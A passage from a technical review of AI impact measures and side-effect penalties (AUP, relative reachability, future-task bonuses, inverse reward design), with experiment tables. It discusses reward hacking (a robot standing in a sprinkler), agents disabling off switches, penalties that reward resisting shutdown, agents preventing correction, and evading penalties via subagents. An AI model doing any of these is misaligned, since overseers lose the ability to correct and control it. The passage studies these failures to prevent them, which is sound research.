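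Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract √χ² from the proxy reward, with a weight based on the correlation. In this example the weight is about 1.9, so B scores 8 and C scores −49. The system runs B, even though nobody has told it that the compound is harmful.

If the operators had never run C, the designer's values would match the true values wherever the operators went, giving a correlation of 1. The weight on √χ² would then be zero, and the theorem wouldn't apply to C. Avoiding C would depend entirely on enforcing the theorem's condition that the system do only what the operators sometimes do.

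To apply this to an impact measure, the designer can treat the whole penalised reward, including the value functions, as the proxy. The theorem then requires the value functions to make the penalised reward correlate with the true reward in the states the base policy visits. This is much weaker than Lindner and colleagues' requirement that the functions approximate R_env in every state. However, the agent has to stay close to the base policy's behaviour, even when something new would be harmless and better. The designer also has to estimate r, which requires some information about the true reward.

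*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on this approach by training the agent against the worst reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy. Its lower limit on the gain from always running B is nearly 20 points instead of 18. But the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward where the base policy never goes, so the worst case there is unlimited. Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and identifies the features that would do the most damage if the proxy were wrong about them. That would help the designer of an impact measure who had listed the compound but given it the wrong weight, though not one who had never heard of it.

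### What the experiments have tested

Laidlaw and colleagues compared agents with and without their penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in four simulated environments, where higher is better. Besides the traffic simulation, there is one where the agent controls lockdowns in a pandemic and another where it gives insulin to patients with diabetes. In the last, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

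| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with √χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

In every case, optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy without the penalty and better with it, though in the pandemic simulation the penalty recovered little of the possible gain. The results use whichever penalty weight gave the highest true reward, but a designer normally couldn't measure the true reward.

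Small differences also accumulate in the insulin simulation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions failed to improve on the base policy, whereas penalizing differences in the states and actions reached did much better.

In all these experiments, the error was in the main reward function. So far, only theory and constructed cases such as reaction C support the claim that wrong auxiliary values lead an agent with an impact penalty to cause harm. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random, so they tested values that carry no information about what people want, not values that are wrong about a particular harm. A direct test could use the Box world, with auxiliary functions that ignore where the box is or reward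 the agent for having it in a corner. Researchers could gradually increase the error and record when the agent starts pushing the box into a corner.

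## Can randomly chosen goals stand in for the true values?

A designer who can't write correct value functions might be able to use random ones instead. AUP agents avoided several kinds of damage even though their auxiliary reward functions were drawn at random. If this works in general, it answers the objection from Lindner and colleagues, because nobody has to approximate R_env. Whether it works in general depends on why it worked in the experiments.

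### The bet

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward function wrong at first and correct it later. They describe this as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent follows the best policy for it, and the designers supply a better function when they notice a mistake. The aim is to lose as little true reward as possible over the whole game. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose only a few minutes, but if it wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the reward function won't repair the machine. The agent therefore has to keep the right goal achievable, without knowing what it is, until the correction arrives.

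Turner and colleagues hypothesize that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any of its products. If breaking something important makes most goals harder to achieve, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one too.

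Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that there was no formal explanation for this when the first paper came out, only intuitions. For example, an agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and one that becomes faster probably gets better at many.

Suppose a robot at a fork can go left to one room or right to two, and can't come back. If each room is given a random value, the best room is on the right two times out of three, so going left is worse for two-thirds of random goals. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved results of this kind for a broad class of environments, in which most reward functions favour staying active and keeping options open. But the true goal isn't a random draw. If the only thing people want is in the left room, the robot should go left, even though most random goals favour going right.

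For changes that the agent can reverse, no bet is necessary. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if the agent can get from state s to state s′ and back, taking at most k steps each way, then for every reward function R with rewards between 0 and 1:

|V_R(s) − V_R(s′)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.996 and k = 3, no value can change by more than about 3, out of a possible 250, and this holds for the true reward, whatever it is. The bound only limits changes in what the agent *could* achieve, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will mop up the paint. The assumption that random goals can stand in for the true values concerns changes that are slow or impossible to undo.

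### Five gridworlds

The 2019 study tested AUP in five small worlds. In each one, the agent earns 1 point for its task and loses 2 points on a hidden score if it causes a particular side effect:

- **Options:** the shortest path pushes a crate into a corner, as in the Box world.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the route, and the person disappears if the agent bumps into them.
- **Correction:** the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off switch.
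- **Offset:** the agent earns its point by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

By default, Turner and colleagues used thirty auxiliary functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A *model-free* agent, which learns from experience without a model to predict the results of its actions, estimated the values of these functions over 6,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, moving at random for the first 4,000 episodes. The other agents with a penalty and the relative reachability agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The planning versions of AUP reused the values that the model-free agent had learned.

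| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
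| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model-free agent failed Correction because, without rollouts, it could not detect the delayed effect of disabling the switch. It was also sensitive to the discount factor γ. With a low γ, the auxiliary values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a large penalty. The agent took too long to learn the values when γ was very close to 1. In Options, it did best with γ at about 0.996.

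Most of the table concerns the baseline, the summary function and the rollouts. Only Options and Damage test whether the penalty picks up harm to something in the environment, and every agent with a penalty passed both, including relative reachability, which tracks every state instead of a random set of goals. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it used their baseline and counted all changes. So there is no reason from these experiments to think that random goals detect harm better than reachability. Random goals do take less computation, because AUP needs only as many value functions as the designer chooses to draw. The study didn't include an agent with auxiliary goals chosen for their relevance, so we can't tell from it how much the designer gives up by choosing at random.

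### Why five goals were enough

When the researchers varied the number of auxiliary functions, they found that five were enough. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals are related, arguing that otherwise a designer would have to draw an enormous number of functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

The argument supports a correlation, but a simple calculation suggests that the correlation comes from lost options. Suppose the agent can reach any remaining state and stay there, and is patient enough that travel time hardly matters. The value of a random goal then depends on the highest-reward state the agent can still reach. If a side effect puts half of all states out of reach, a random goal has a one-in-two chance of losing value, because its highest-reward state is equally likely to be in either half. The chance that none of the five goals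 loses value is (½)⁵, about 3 per cent.

The chance that random goals register a side effect depends on the fraction of states it removes, not on how many states the world has. In Options, a crate in the corner can never move again, so the agent loses every state where the crate is somewhere else. A few random goals will almost certainly register that. If a side effect removed only 1 per cent of the states, five goals would register it 5 per cent of the time and thirty goals 26 per cent of the time. Five goals were enough in these worlds because the side effects removed a large fraction of the states.

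### SafeLife

Each gridworld has dozens of states and one possible side effect. For a harder test, Turner and colleagues used SafeLife, a suite that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley described in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It turns Conway's Game of Life into a game with billions of states. Each cell on a large grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the grid. The agent moves around, creating and destroying adjacent cells. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red ones.

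The levels also contain green patterns, which aren't part of the reward function. The hidden side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the score. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking past, because its presence freezes the cells around it.

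Giving every state its own random reward was impractical here because any one of millions of states could be the best for a given function, and an agent would need far too much experience to learn the values. The researchers instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and used its observations to train an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress observations and then reconstruct them. This one compressed each observation to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent, which used no rollouts, spent the next million steps learning the values for this reward and the remaining steps, usually 3.9 million, learning its task with the AUP penalty.

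The researchers compared AUP with two other penalties and with an agent trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. The *random projection* is AUP with a cruder auxiliary reward, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in a shrunken image of the screen. The *state-change penalty* roughly counts the cells that differ from the start of the episode. The table shows each agent's side effects as a share of the unpenalised agent's.

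| Task | AUP: side effects | AUP: reward | Random projection | State-change penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher than unpenalised | Weak | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same | No improvement over unpenalised | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
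| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of unpenalised | 52% of the side effects, same reward as AUP | Usually no reward at all |

A penalty based on a single goal that nobody had designed to protect green patterns reduced the damage to them on all four tasks, and on three of them it did so without reducing the agent's reward. This result is impressive because the penalty had no information about the green cells, and it surprised the researchers.

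The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually four randomly generated sets of eight levels per task. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, with different levels, the same version of AUP caused just over half of the unpenalised agent's side effects, rather than 27.8 per cent. The paper's appendix reports that performance seems to depend on which levels the generator produces. Side effects tended to rise as the agents trained on more levels, though AUP still beat the unpenalised agent in every comparison.

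The state-change penalty did well on the first three tasks because nothing in those levels moves unless the agent disturbs it, so counting changed cells nearly reproduces the hidden score. In the fourth task, yellow cells appear at random, and the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. The agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP avoids this problem because it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It also penalizes the agent only slightly for moving a crate that it can put back, which may explain why AUP earned more reward.

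The hidden score treats all green patterns alike. SafeLife therefore tests whether an agent disturbs less, and an agent can score well without distinguishing the patterns people value from the rest.

### How random was the SafeLife goal?

Some arbitrary goals work much better than others. The random projection contained as little information about human preferences as the autoencoder, yet it barely reduced side effects on two of the four tasks. (According to one sentence in the paper, it also did extremely poorly on the fourth, but this conflicts with the numbers in the table and the paper's own discussion.)

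A likely reason is that the autoencoder learned something about the environment. To reconstruct a screen from one number, it has to encode whatever varies most between screens. A reward based on that number probably responds when patterns break up and spread, since that changes much of what the agent sees. The researchers suggested that the autoencoder gave the reward more structure, which made its values easier to learn. Neither explanation involves human values, and both suggest that the method would be less sensitive to damage that hardly changes what the agent sees, such as a colourless poison in the groundwater.

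Turner and colleagues also tried two, four and eight auxiliary functions on the easy building task. Agents with more than two did poorly, although adding functions had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. This result surprised the researchers, who had no explanation for it.

The comparison may not have tested different goals. According to the paper, the autoencoder's output was a single number by default, and in that case the auxiliary reward is that number. An agent with eight auxiliary functions would then have had eight separately learned estimates of the same goal's values. This doesn't explain why the results got worse, but it means we can learn little from them about whether a more varied set of goals would help.

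Puzzlingly, the penalty also sometimes *increased* the reward. The researchers wondered whether it was acting as reward shaping and helping the agent learn faster. If so, part of AUP's success on SafeLife depends on how PPO learns, and might not carry over to an agent that already knows the best policy.

### Lost options and lost worth

The gridworld version of AUP is easier to analyse because every state's reward comes from the same distribution. Suppose again that the agent can reach any remaining state and stay there. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent that can reach n states can get a reward of about n/(n + 1) per step from a random goal.

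In the room with two vases, eight states are reachable at first, and each breakage halves that number. The average goal is worth 0.89 per step with both vases intact, 0.80 with one broken and 0.67 with both broken. Breaking the first vase lowers this value by 0.09, and breaking the second lowers it by 0.13. This reverses the pattern for relative reachability, where the first vase added 0.5 to the penalty and the second added 0.25.

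With a hundred vases, the penalty is absurdly small until the robot has broken nearly all of them. The robot starts with so many reachable states that losing half of them barely changes the value of the best one left. After it has broken 95 vases, it can still reach 64 states, and the average random goal has lost only about 1.5 per cent of its value.

The same thing happens at the chemical plant. Suppose the system can put the plant into 1,000 configurations and the river is either clean or permanently polluted, which makes 2,000 states. Polluting the river leaves 1,000 states and lowers the average reward for a random goal from 0.9995 to 0.9990 per step, a loss of about 0.05 per cent. If the system instead jams a valve and can then reach only ten configurations, each with a clean or polluted river, the loss is 4.7 per cent, so the penalty for jamming the valve is more than ninety times the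 penalty for polluting the river.

Suppose the true reward is 1 point per step for a clean river, and a plant's waste permanently pollutes the river. The true reward drops to zero for every later step, but the average penalty from random goals is small because the plant can still do nearly everything it could do before. The average penalty would be exactly the same if the waste permanently changed the river's colour and did no harm. When every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the average penalty depends only on which states lead to which, so swapping the labels "toxic" and "harmless" can't affect it.

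In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues proved a related result about how an agent should behave if it will only learn the true reward function later. The best policy depends on the reward the agent can expect in the meantime and its *power* when it learns the true function, meaning how well it could then do on average across all the goals it might be given. If every state has the same expected reward, the agent's actions don't affect the reward it expects in the meantime, so only power matters. Keeping options open is therefore the right policy for an agent that knows nothing about which states are good. But the plant's designers know they would rather have a clean river than a polluted one, and random goals don't reflect that preference.

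AUP's penalty measures changes in power only approximately. If an action raises one goal's value by 3 and lowers another's by 3, the average doesn't change, but AUP counts a change of 3 for each. Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* says the penalty responds mainly to changes in power and secondarily to many small shifts up and down. The 2022 paper reports that a penalty on the change in average ability produced the same behaviour as AUP in two gridworlds. That would fit Turner's description, but the paper's formula has no absolute value, so taken literally it rewards the agent for *losing* ability. The result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the experiments used the formula as written.

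### A test on a thousand other goals

The 2022 paper also tested this assumption more directly. The researchers trained an AUP agent with twenty random auxiliary functions in Options and Damage, then drew 1,000 random goals that it had never encountered. For each goal, they calculated how much reward the agent would collect if it followed its usual policy for ten steps and then switched to the best policy for that goal. They did the same for an agent without a penalty.

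AUP scored higher on 78 per cent of the new goals in Options but on only 49 per cent in Damage, where the median difference was slightly negative. Its average in Damage was still a little higher because a minority of goals benefited a lot.

AUP did far better on the goal the designers had in mind, which rewards finishing the task and penalises the side effect, gaining 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. It lost only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage on the exact opposite goal, under which the designers want the crate in the corner or the person gone. An agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner later.

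The Damage result is awkward for the bet. The agent protected the right goal without making the typical random goal any easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues said that they didn't know why the two worlds differed. One possible reason is that many random goals are easier to achieve with the person gone. The agent can't hold the world in the state that such a goal rewards most while someone keeps pacing through it, so sparing the person only delays the best plan. AUP would still discourage the collision, since it penalises changes in either direction and the collision makes some goals harder to achieve. If this is right, the person was safe because the collision would have changed many values, not because most goals depended on the person being there.

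### Effects far from the agent

Both sets of experiments involve agents that physically handle things around them. In a note added to the essay in June 2021, Turner expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for agents that are less capable than humans and serve one person, but thought it would have problems outside physical settings. When a robot breaks something nearby, the damage tends to affect what the robot can do next, whereas an effect on the other side of the world may not change the agent's auxiliary values at all.

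This makes the pollution problem worse. In the calculation above, the system could distinguish a clean river from a polluted one, and about half of the random goals lost a little value. If the pollution surfaces fifty kilometres downstream, where the system has no sensors and no work to do, its values for the random goals might all stay the same. Drawing more random goals over the same observations wouldn't help.

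### What came later

There is little evidence from outside the original group. Turner was the lead author of all three experimental papers, and independent replications of the random-goal results appear to be few, if any. The few later projects that build on this work mostly replace the random goals with something more informative.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also uses SafeLife, but it trains a separate safety agent on the benchmark's own side-effect signal, so that agent learns from information about which changes count as damage. AUP did not use this information. The scores in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* likewise measure whatever the designers choose. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites AUP mainly for contrast, noting that the future options AUP protects are the agent's own.

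Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that better-chosen goals would do more than random ones. They imagined training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products with the factory's equipment. A later AUP agent with a more ambitious task could reuse the values learned in all three jobs and would be penalized for anything that interfered with those jobs. The designer wouldn't have to list the ways a vase can break, but somebody would still have to think of the groundwater, because the agent would protect it only if one of its earlier jobs had depended on it.

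## Can uncertainty about the true goal replace a specification?

A probability distribution over goals might avoid the problems with random goals, which contain no information about what people want, and with hand-picked goals, which contain the designer's mistakes. The designer would only have to judge how plausible each goal is, and could give even an unlikely goal some weight. But somebody has to supply the distribution, so errors in the values may become errors in the probabilities.

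### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. They treat the current task as the first of two. The agent doesn't know what the second will be, and it will have to start from whatever state the first one leaves behind. At each step, the agent receives a bonus for being well placed:

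r_aux(s) = λ · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F is the agent's *prior* over future tasks, its distribution before it learns anything, and F(i) is the probability of task i. Each task consists of reaching one particular state and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, so Vᵢ(s) is E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there from s. The weight λ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. The factor D(s) is the probability that the future task starts next. Treating γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step, D(s) is 1 − γ while that task is running and 1 once it has ended.

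The weights wₓ in a value-difference measure could be any numbers, whereas F(i) is the probability of a future task, which a designer can try to estimate. But that probability doesn't reflect how much the task matters. Suppose 30 per cent of future tasks need the coffee machine and 0.1 per cent need the fire extinguisher. Since every task gives a reward of 1, the agent loses three hundred times as much expected reward by wrecking the coffee machine as by wrecking the extinguisher. The designer could correct this by exaggerating the probability of a fire, but F would then be a set of hand-picked weights, like wₓ.

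Krakovna and colleagues avoid the estimation problem by using a uniform prior over all possible goal states, F(i) = 1/|S|. They expect the simple tasks of reaching these states to cover most complex tasks, since an agent that spares each of two vases can also do a task that needs both. This argument is about which tasks are covered and doesn't help determine how much each one matters.

The uniform prior also gives the agent a reason to interfere. In the two-state example from the discussion of baselines, the world moves from x₀ to x₁ by default and can't go back. From x₀, the agent can complete task 0 immediately and task 1 in one step, so the sum in the formula is F(0) + γF(1). From x₁, it can complete only task 1, so the sum is F(1). The agent does better by holding the world in x₀ exactly when:

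F(0) + γF(1) > F(1), or equivalently F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With a uniform prior and γ = 0.99, x₀ scores 0.995 and x₁ scores 0.5, so the agent interferes.

The baseline filter changes these scores by counting a task only from the moment when a reference agent that had followed the baseline could also have finished it. The value becomes E[γ^max(N, N′)], where N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. Once the reference agent is in x₁, it can never complete task 0, so that task adds 0 to both scores. Task 1 is worth 1 from x₁ and γ from x₀. The scores are now 0.5 for x₁ and 0.495 for x₀, so the agent lets the world change from x₀ to x₁.

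The filter partly makes up for a bad prior. In the sushi restaurant, people want the customer to eat. Even without a filter, a prior that put more than 99 per cent of its weight on states where the customer has eaten would remove the incentive to take the dish. With the filter, the designer does not have to know about that preference.

### Exact values and learned ones

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. Sushi and Box are as before, but Vase is now a room with a vase on the shortest path. In the two Soko-coin worlds, adapted from the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to collect two or three coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places where nobody can retrieve them. For comparison, one agent got a bonus only for being able to return to its starting state. The table gives the average number of incidents per episode.

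| Bonus | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact values, filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned values, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned values, filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

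With exact values and the filter, the agent caused no side effects in the three side-effect worlds small enough for the method. The reversibility bonus worked only in Vase. In the other side-effect worlds, the task makes it impossible to return to the starting state, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to avoid side effects. For instance, coins disappear when the agent collects them.

The learned version uses one neural network to estimate the value of a state for a given goal. It removed 88 per cent of the side effects in Vase, 78 per cent in Box, about 74 per cent with two coins and 65 per cent with three. Both versions drew goals uniformly, and the agents had stopped exploring by the time the researchers counted incidents, so most of the remaining damage probably comes from errors in the estimated values. The learned version also used a lower discount factor, 0.95 instead of 0.99. An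 agent therefore needs accurate values as well as a suitable prior, and in these tests the estimates did less well in the more complicated worlds.

These results are more useful than those from 2018 because a designer can choose λ the same way without a hidden performance score. The researchers set λ to the highest value at which the agent still collected its full task reward, or 90 per cent of it with learned values. But as in the earlier tests, none of the worlds contained both a valuable object and a worthless one, so the tests could not show whether a uniform prior would go wrong in that way.

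### Deriving a penalty from a later correction

Krakovna and colleagues assumed that preserving future tasks was the right aim. In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues derived something similar from a *delayed-specification game*. The agent begins with a prior over whole reward functions. At each step, people reveal the true one with probability p, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. Until then, the agent gets no information about which one is true.

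Let R̄(s) be the reward of state s averaged over the prior, and let V̄(s) be the average value of s if the agent already knew which reward function was true. The agent is still waiting after step t with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and in that case it expects R̄(s_t) for that step. People reveal the truth at exactly step t with probability p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, and the agent then expects V̄(s_t) from that point on. Collecting the terms for each step shows that the agent should maximise the sum of

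R̄(s_t) + p/(1 − p) · V̄(s_t)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Now take a baseline history b_t, in which the agent follows some fixed policy such as doing nothing. The agent's real actions can't change the values along that history, so subtracting them leaves the best policy as it was:

R̄(s_t) − p/(1 − p) · [ V̄(b_t) − V̄(s_t) ]

This is a value-difference penalty. Its weights are the prior probabilities, its summary function is the signed form, and λ equals p/(1 − p). If people expect to correct the agent after 11 steps on average, p is 1/11 and λ is 0.1.

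Let q be the probability that people will turn out to want flowers in the vase, which would be worth 10. Breaking the vase saves the robot 2 points and lowers V̄ by 10q. The penalty is 0.1 × 10q, or q, at every step until the correction comes, so the expected total is 10q if γ is close to 1. The robot therefore goes around the vase if q is above 20 per cent and breaks it if q is lower. A designer who forgot the vase has in effect set q to zero, so the robot breaks it whatever p is.

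Unlike a prior over goal states, a prior over reward functions can at least represent how much an outcome matters. If a fire has a probability of 0.1 per cent and having a working extinguisher in that fire earns a reward of 10,000, the extinguisher counts as much as a certain reward of 10, but someone still has to specify the 10,000.

The derivation doesn't justify existing measures in detail. The baseline cancels out, so it can't discourage interference. The resulting summary function is also the one that rewards an agent for resisting being turned off. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game, and they call the choice of baseline and summary function "more of an art than a science". The game also assumes that the correction arrives whatever the agent does, but they warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it or wander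 too far away for anyone to reach it.

Turner and colleagues give the example of an Uber driver who waits near many likely customers. A driver can learn from experience where customers tend to be, but nobody has comparable experience of which reward functions turn out to be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is itself hard to specify. They suggest that existing methods work because those methods are fairly insensitive to the prior, but they leave this for later work to clarify.

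The two gridworld tests described in the previous section suggest that the choice of prior matters a lot. With a prior spread over random goals, AUP's average lead over the unpenalised agent was 15.59 points in Options and 1.22 in Damage, compared with 472 and 495 when all the weight was on the intended goal. The agents behaved the same way under both priors, and only the scoring changed. A designer who judged the agents by random goals would have seen almost no reason in Damage to prefer the one that didn't bump into the person.

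### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with a particular environment in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) uses this to work out what the designer might have left out. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot that will drive over lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the lawns and paths, so the one she wrote is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

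Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. Write w̃ for the weights Alice chose, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ̃ for the average feature totals that w̃ produces in the training environment. Then:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(κ w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The exponential is large when the behaviour in training scores well under w. κ measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward function. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written, so scoring all behaviour highly does not make w more probable. In training the lava total is zero whatever reward function Alice writes, so the weight on lava has no effect on the exponential or on Z and stays as uncertain as before.

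Uncertainty about the weight for lava doesn't protect the robot by itself. If +10, 0 and −10 are equally likely, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive through the lava to save two steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidate weights and plan for the worst one, which here is −10, so the robot goes around. In the delayed-specification game, maximising expected reward protected the vase if q was high enough, because the robot would learn the goal later and an intact vase kept both possibilities open. Alice's robot doesn't expect to learn the goal later, so its only protection is planning for the worst candidate.

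The researchers tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In a harder one, it saw only 50 numbers per square, and the designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. In both versions, the cautious robot drove into lava less often than one that took the reward function literally. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as target. The cautious robot had to infer from behaviour planned on already classified terrain, which made it harder to work out which reward functions fitted and how uncertain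 they were.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, much as an impact measure requires a baseline. If the designer shifts the features so that one action scores 0 under every candidate, the robot will choose that action unless another scores higher under all of them. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the average feature totals from training worked best. They thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

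Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues both point out that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. At the chemical plant, it would avoid the unknown compound from reaction C, but probably also an unfamiliar way of capturing carbon. It could avoid the compound only if its sensors responded to the compound, since a poison that looks like clean water has the same features as clean water. The true reward also has to be among the candidates, at least approximately, which is hard to satisfy when every candidate is a weighted sum of the available features.

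The method's main assumption is that the written reward was about right in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption. The assumption fails if the designer forgot something that was present in training. Suppose the vase stood on the shortest route in the training room, and the robot initially thinks it equally likely that breaking the vase loses 10 points or none. The designer could have written a reward function that leads to the straight route or one that leads to the detour. The detour is truly worth 42 points, and the straight route is worth 34 if the vase matters and 44 if it doesn't. With κ = 0.5, a designer who cared about the vase would choose the straight-route reward function less than 2 per cent of the time, and one who didn't care would choose it 73 per cent of the time. After reading that reward function, the robot lowers the probability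 that the vase matters from 50 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

The robot has mistaken an oversight for permission to break the vase. Planning for the worst case may still save the vase, depending on how many candidate reward functions the robot samples. The chance that at least one treats the vase as valuable is 22 per cent with ten samples and 91 per cent with a hundred. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes cautious planning more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the samples. Inverse reward design is therefore strongest against surprises like lava and weaker on preferences that familiar surroundings already satisfy, which Shah and colleagues thought designers were most likely to forget.

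### Whose abilities count?

Future tasks and the delayed-specification game both measure what the *agent* could do later. If a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could reach before, but the people who work there can't. A better prior over the robot's own tasks doesn't help, because the robot could still complete any of them. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that an agent can also evade such a penalty by restricting its own future actions while another machine acts on its behalf, since the penalty counts only what the agent itself could do.

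The method from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses other people's value functions instead. An agent that finishes in state s receives an extra reward of

γ · α · Σ P(V) · V(s)

where P(V) is the probability of value function V and the *caring coefficient* α sets how much others count. The functions can reflect what other agents will actually do, not just what the best policy could achieve.

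Their test world is a workshop with a single key, and two agents both need it to build a box. In one version the agents work at the same time, and the first receives a share α of the second's reward.

| Caring coefficient α | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When α is near zero, the first agent leaves with the key. By returning it, the first agent gives up 1 point and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so any α above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. When α is above 1, the first agent lets the other go first, giving up 8 points so that the other can gain 8. The result hardly depends on α because the harm is much larger than the points given up to avoid it.

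In other cases, the outcome depends more on the designer's choices. In one, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the agent crosses the garden, and with 1 it walks around. With 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. In another case, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent that maximises the expected value for others moves the doll closer to most of them. One that considers the worst-off moves it closer to whoever is furthest away, and one that avoids making anybody worse off leaves it where it is. The distribution over value functions is the same each time, so the designer still has to choose between these rules.

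An agent that expects a negative reward for its effects on others may also put off finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen if there is no discounting, every step is penalized and the agent has a guaranteed way to finish. They suggested that designers could get the distribution over value functions from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they did not try to build a realistic one or solve the old problem of comparing people whose rewards are on different scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the same reward to AI agents that affect people with differing values, and notes the same incentive to avoid finishing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* instead keeps a penalty on losses in value functions the agent imagines, and combines it with a model of other people's minds.

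### Measuring people's power instead

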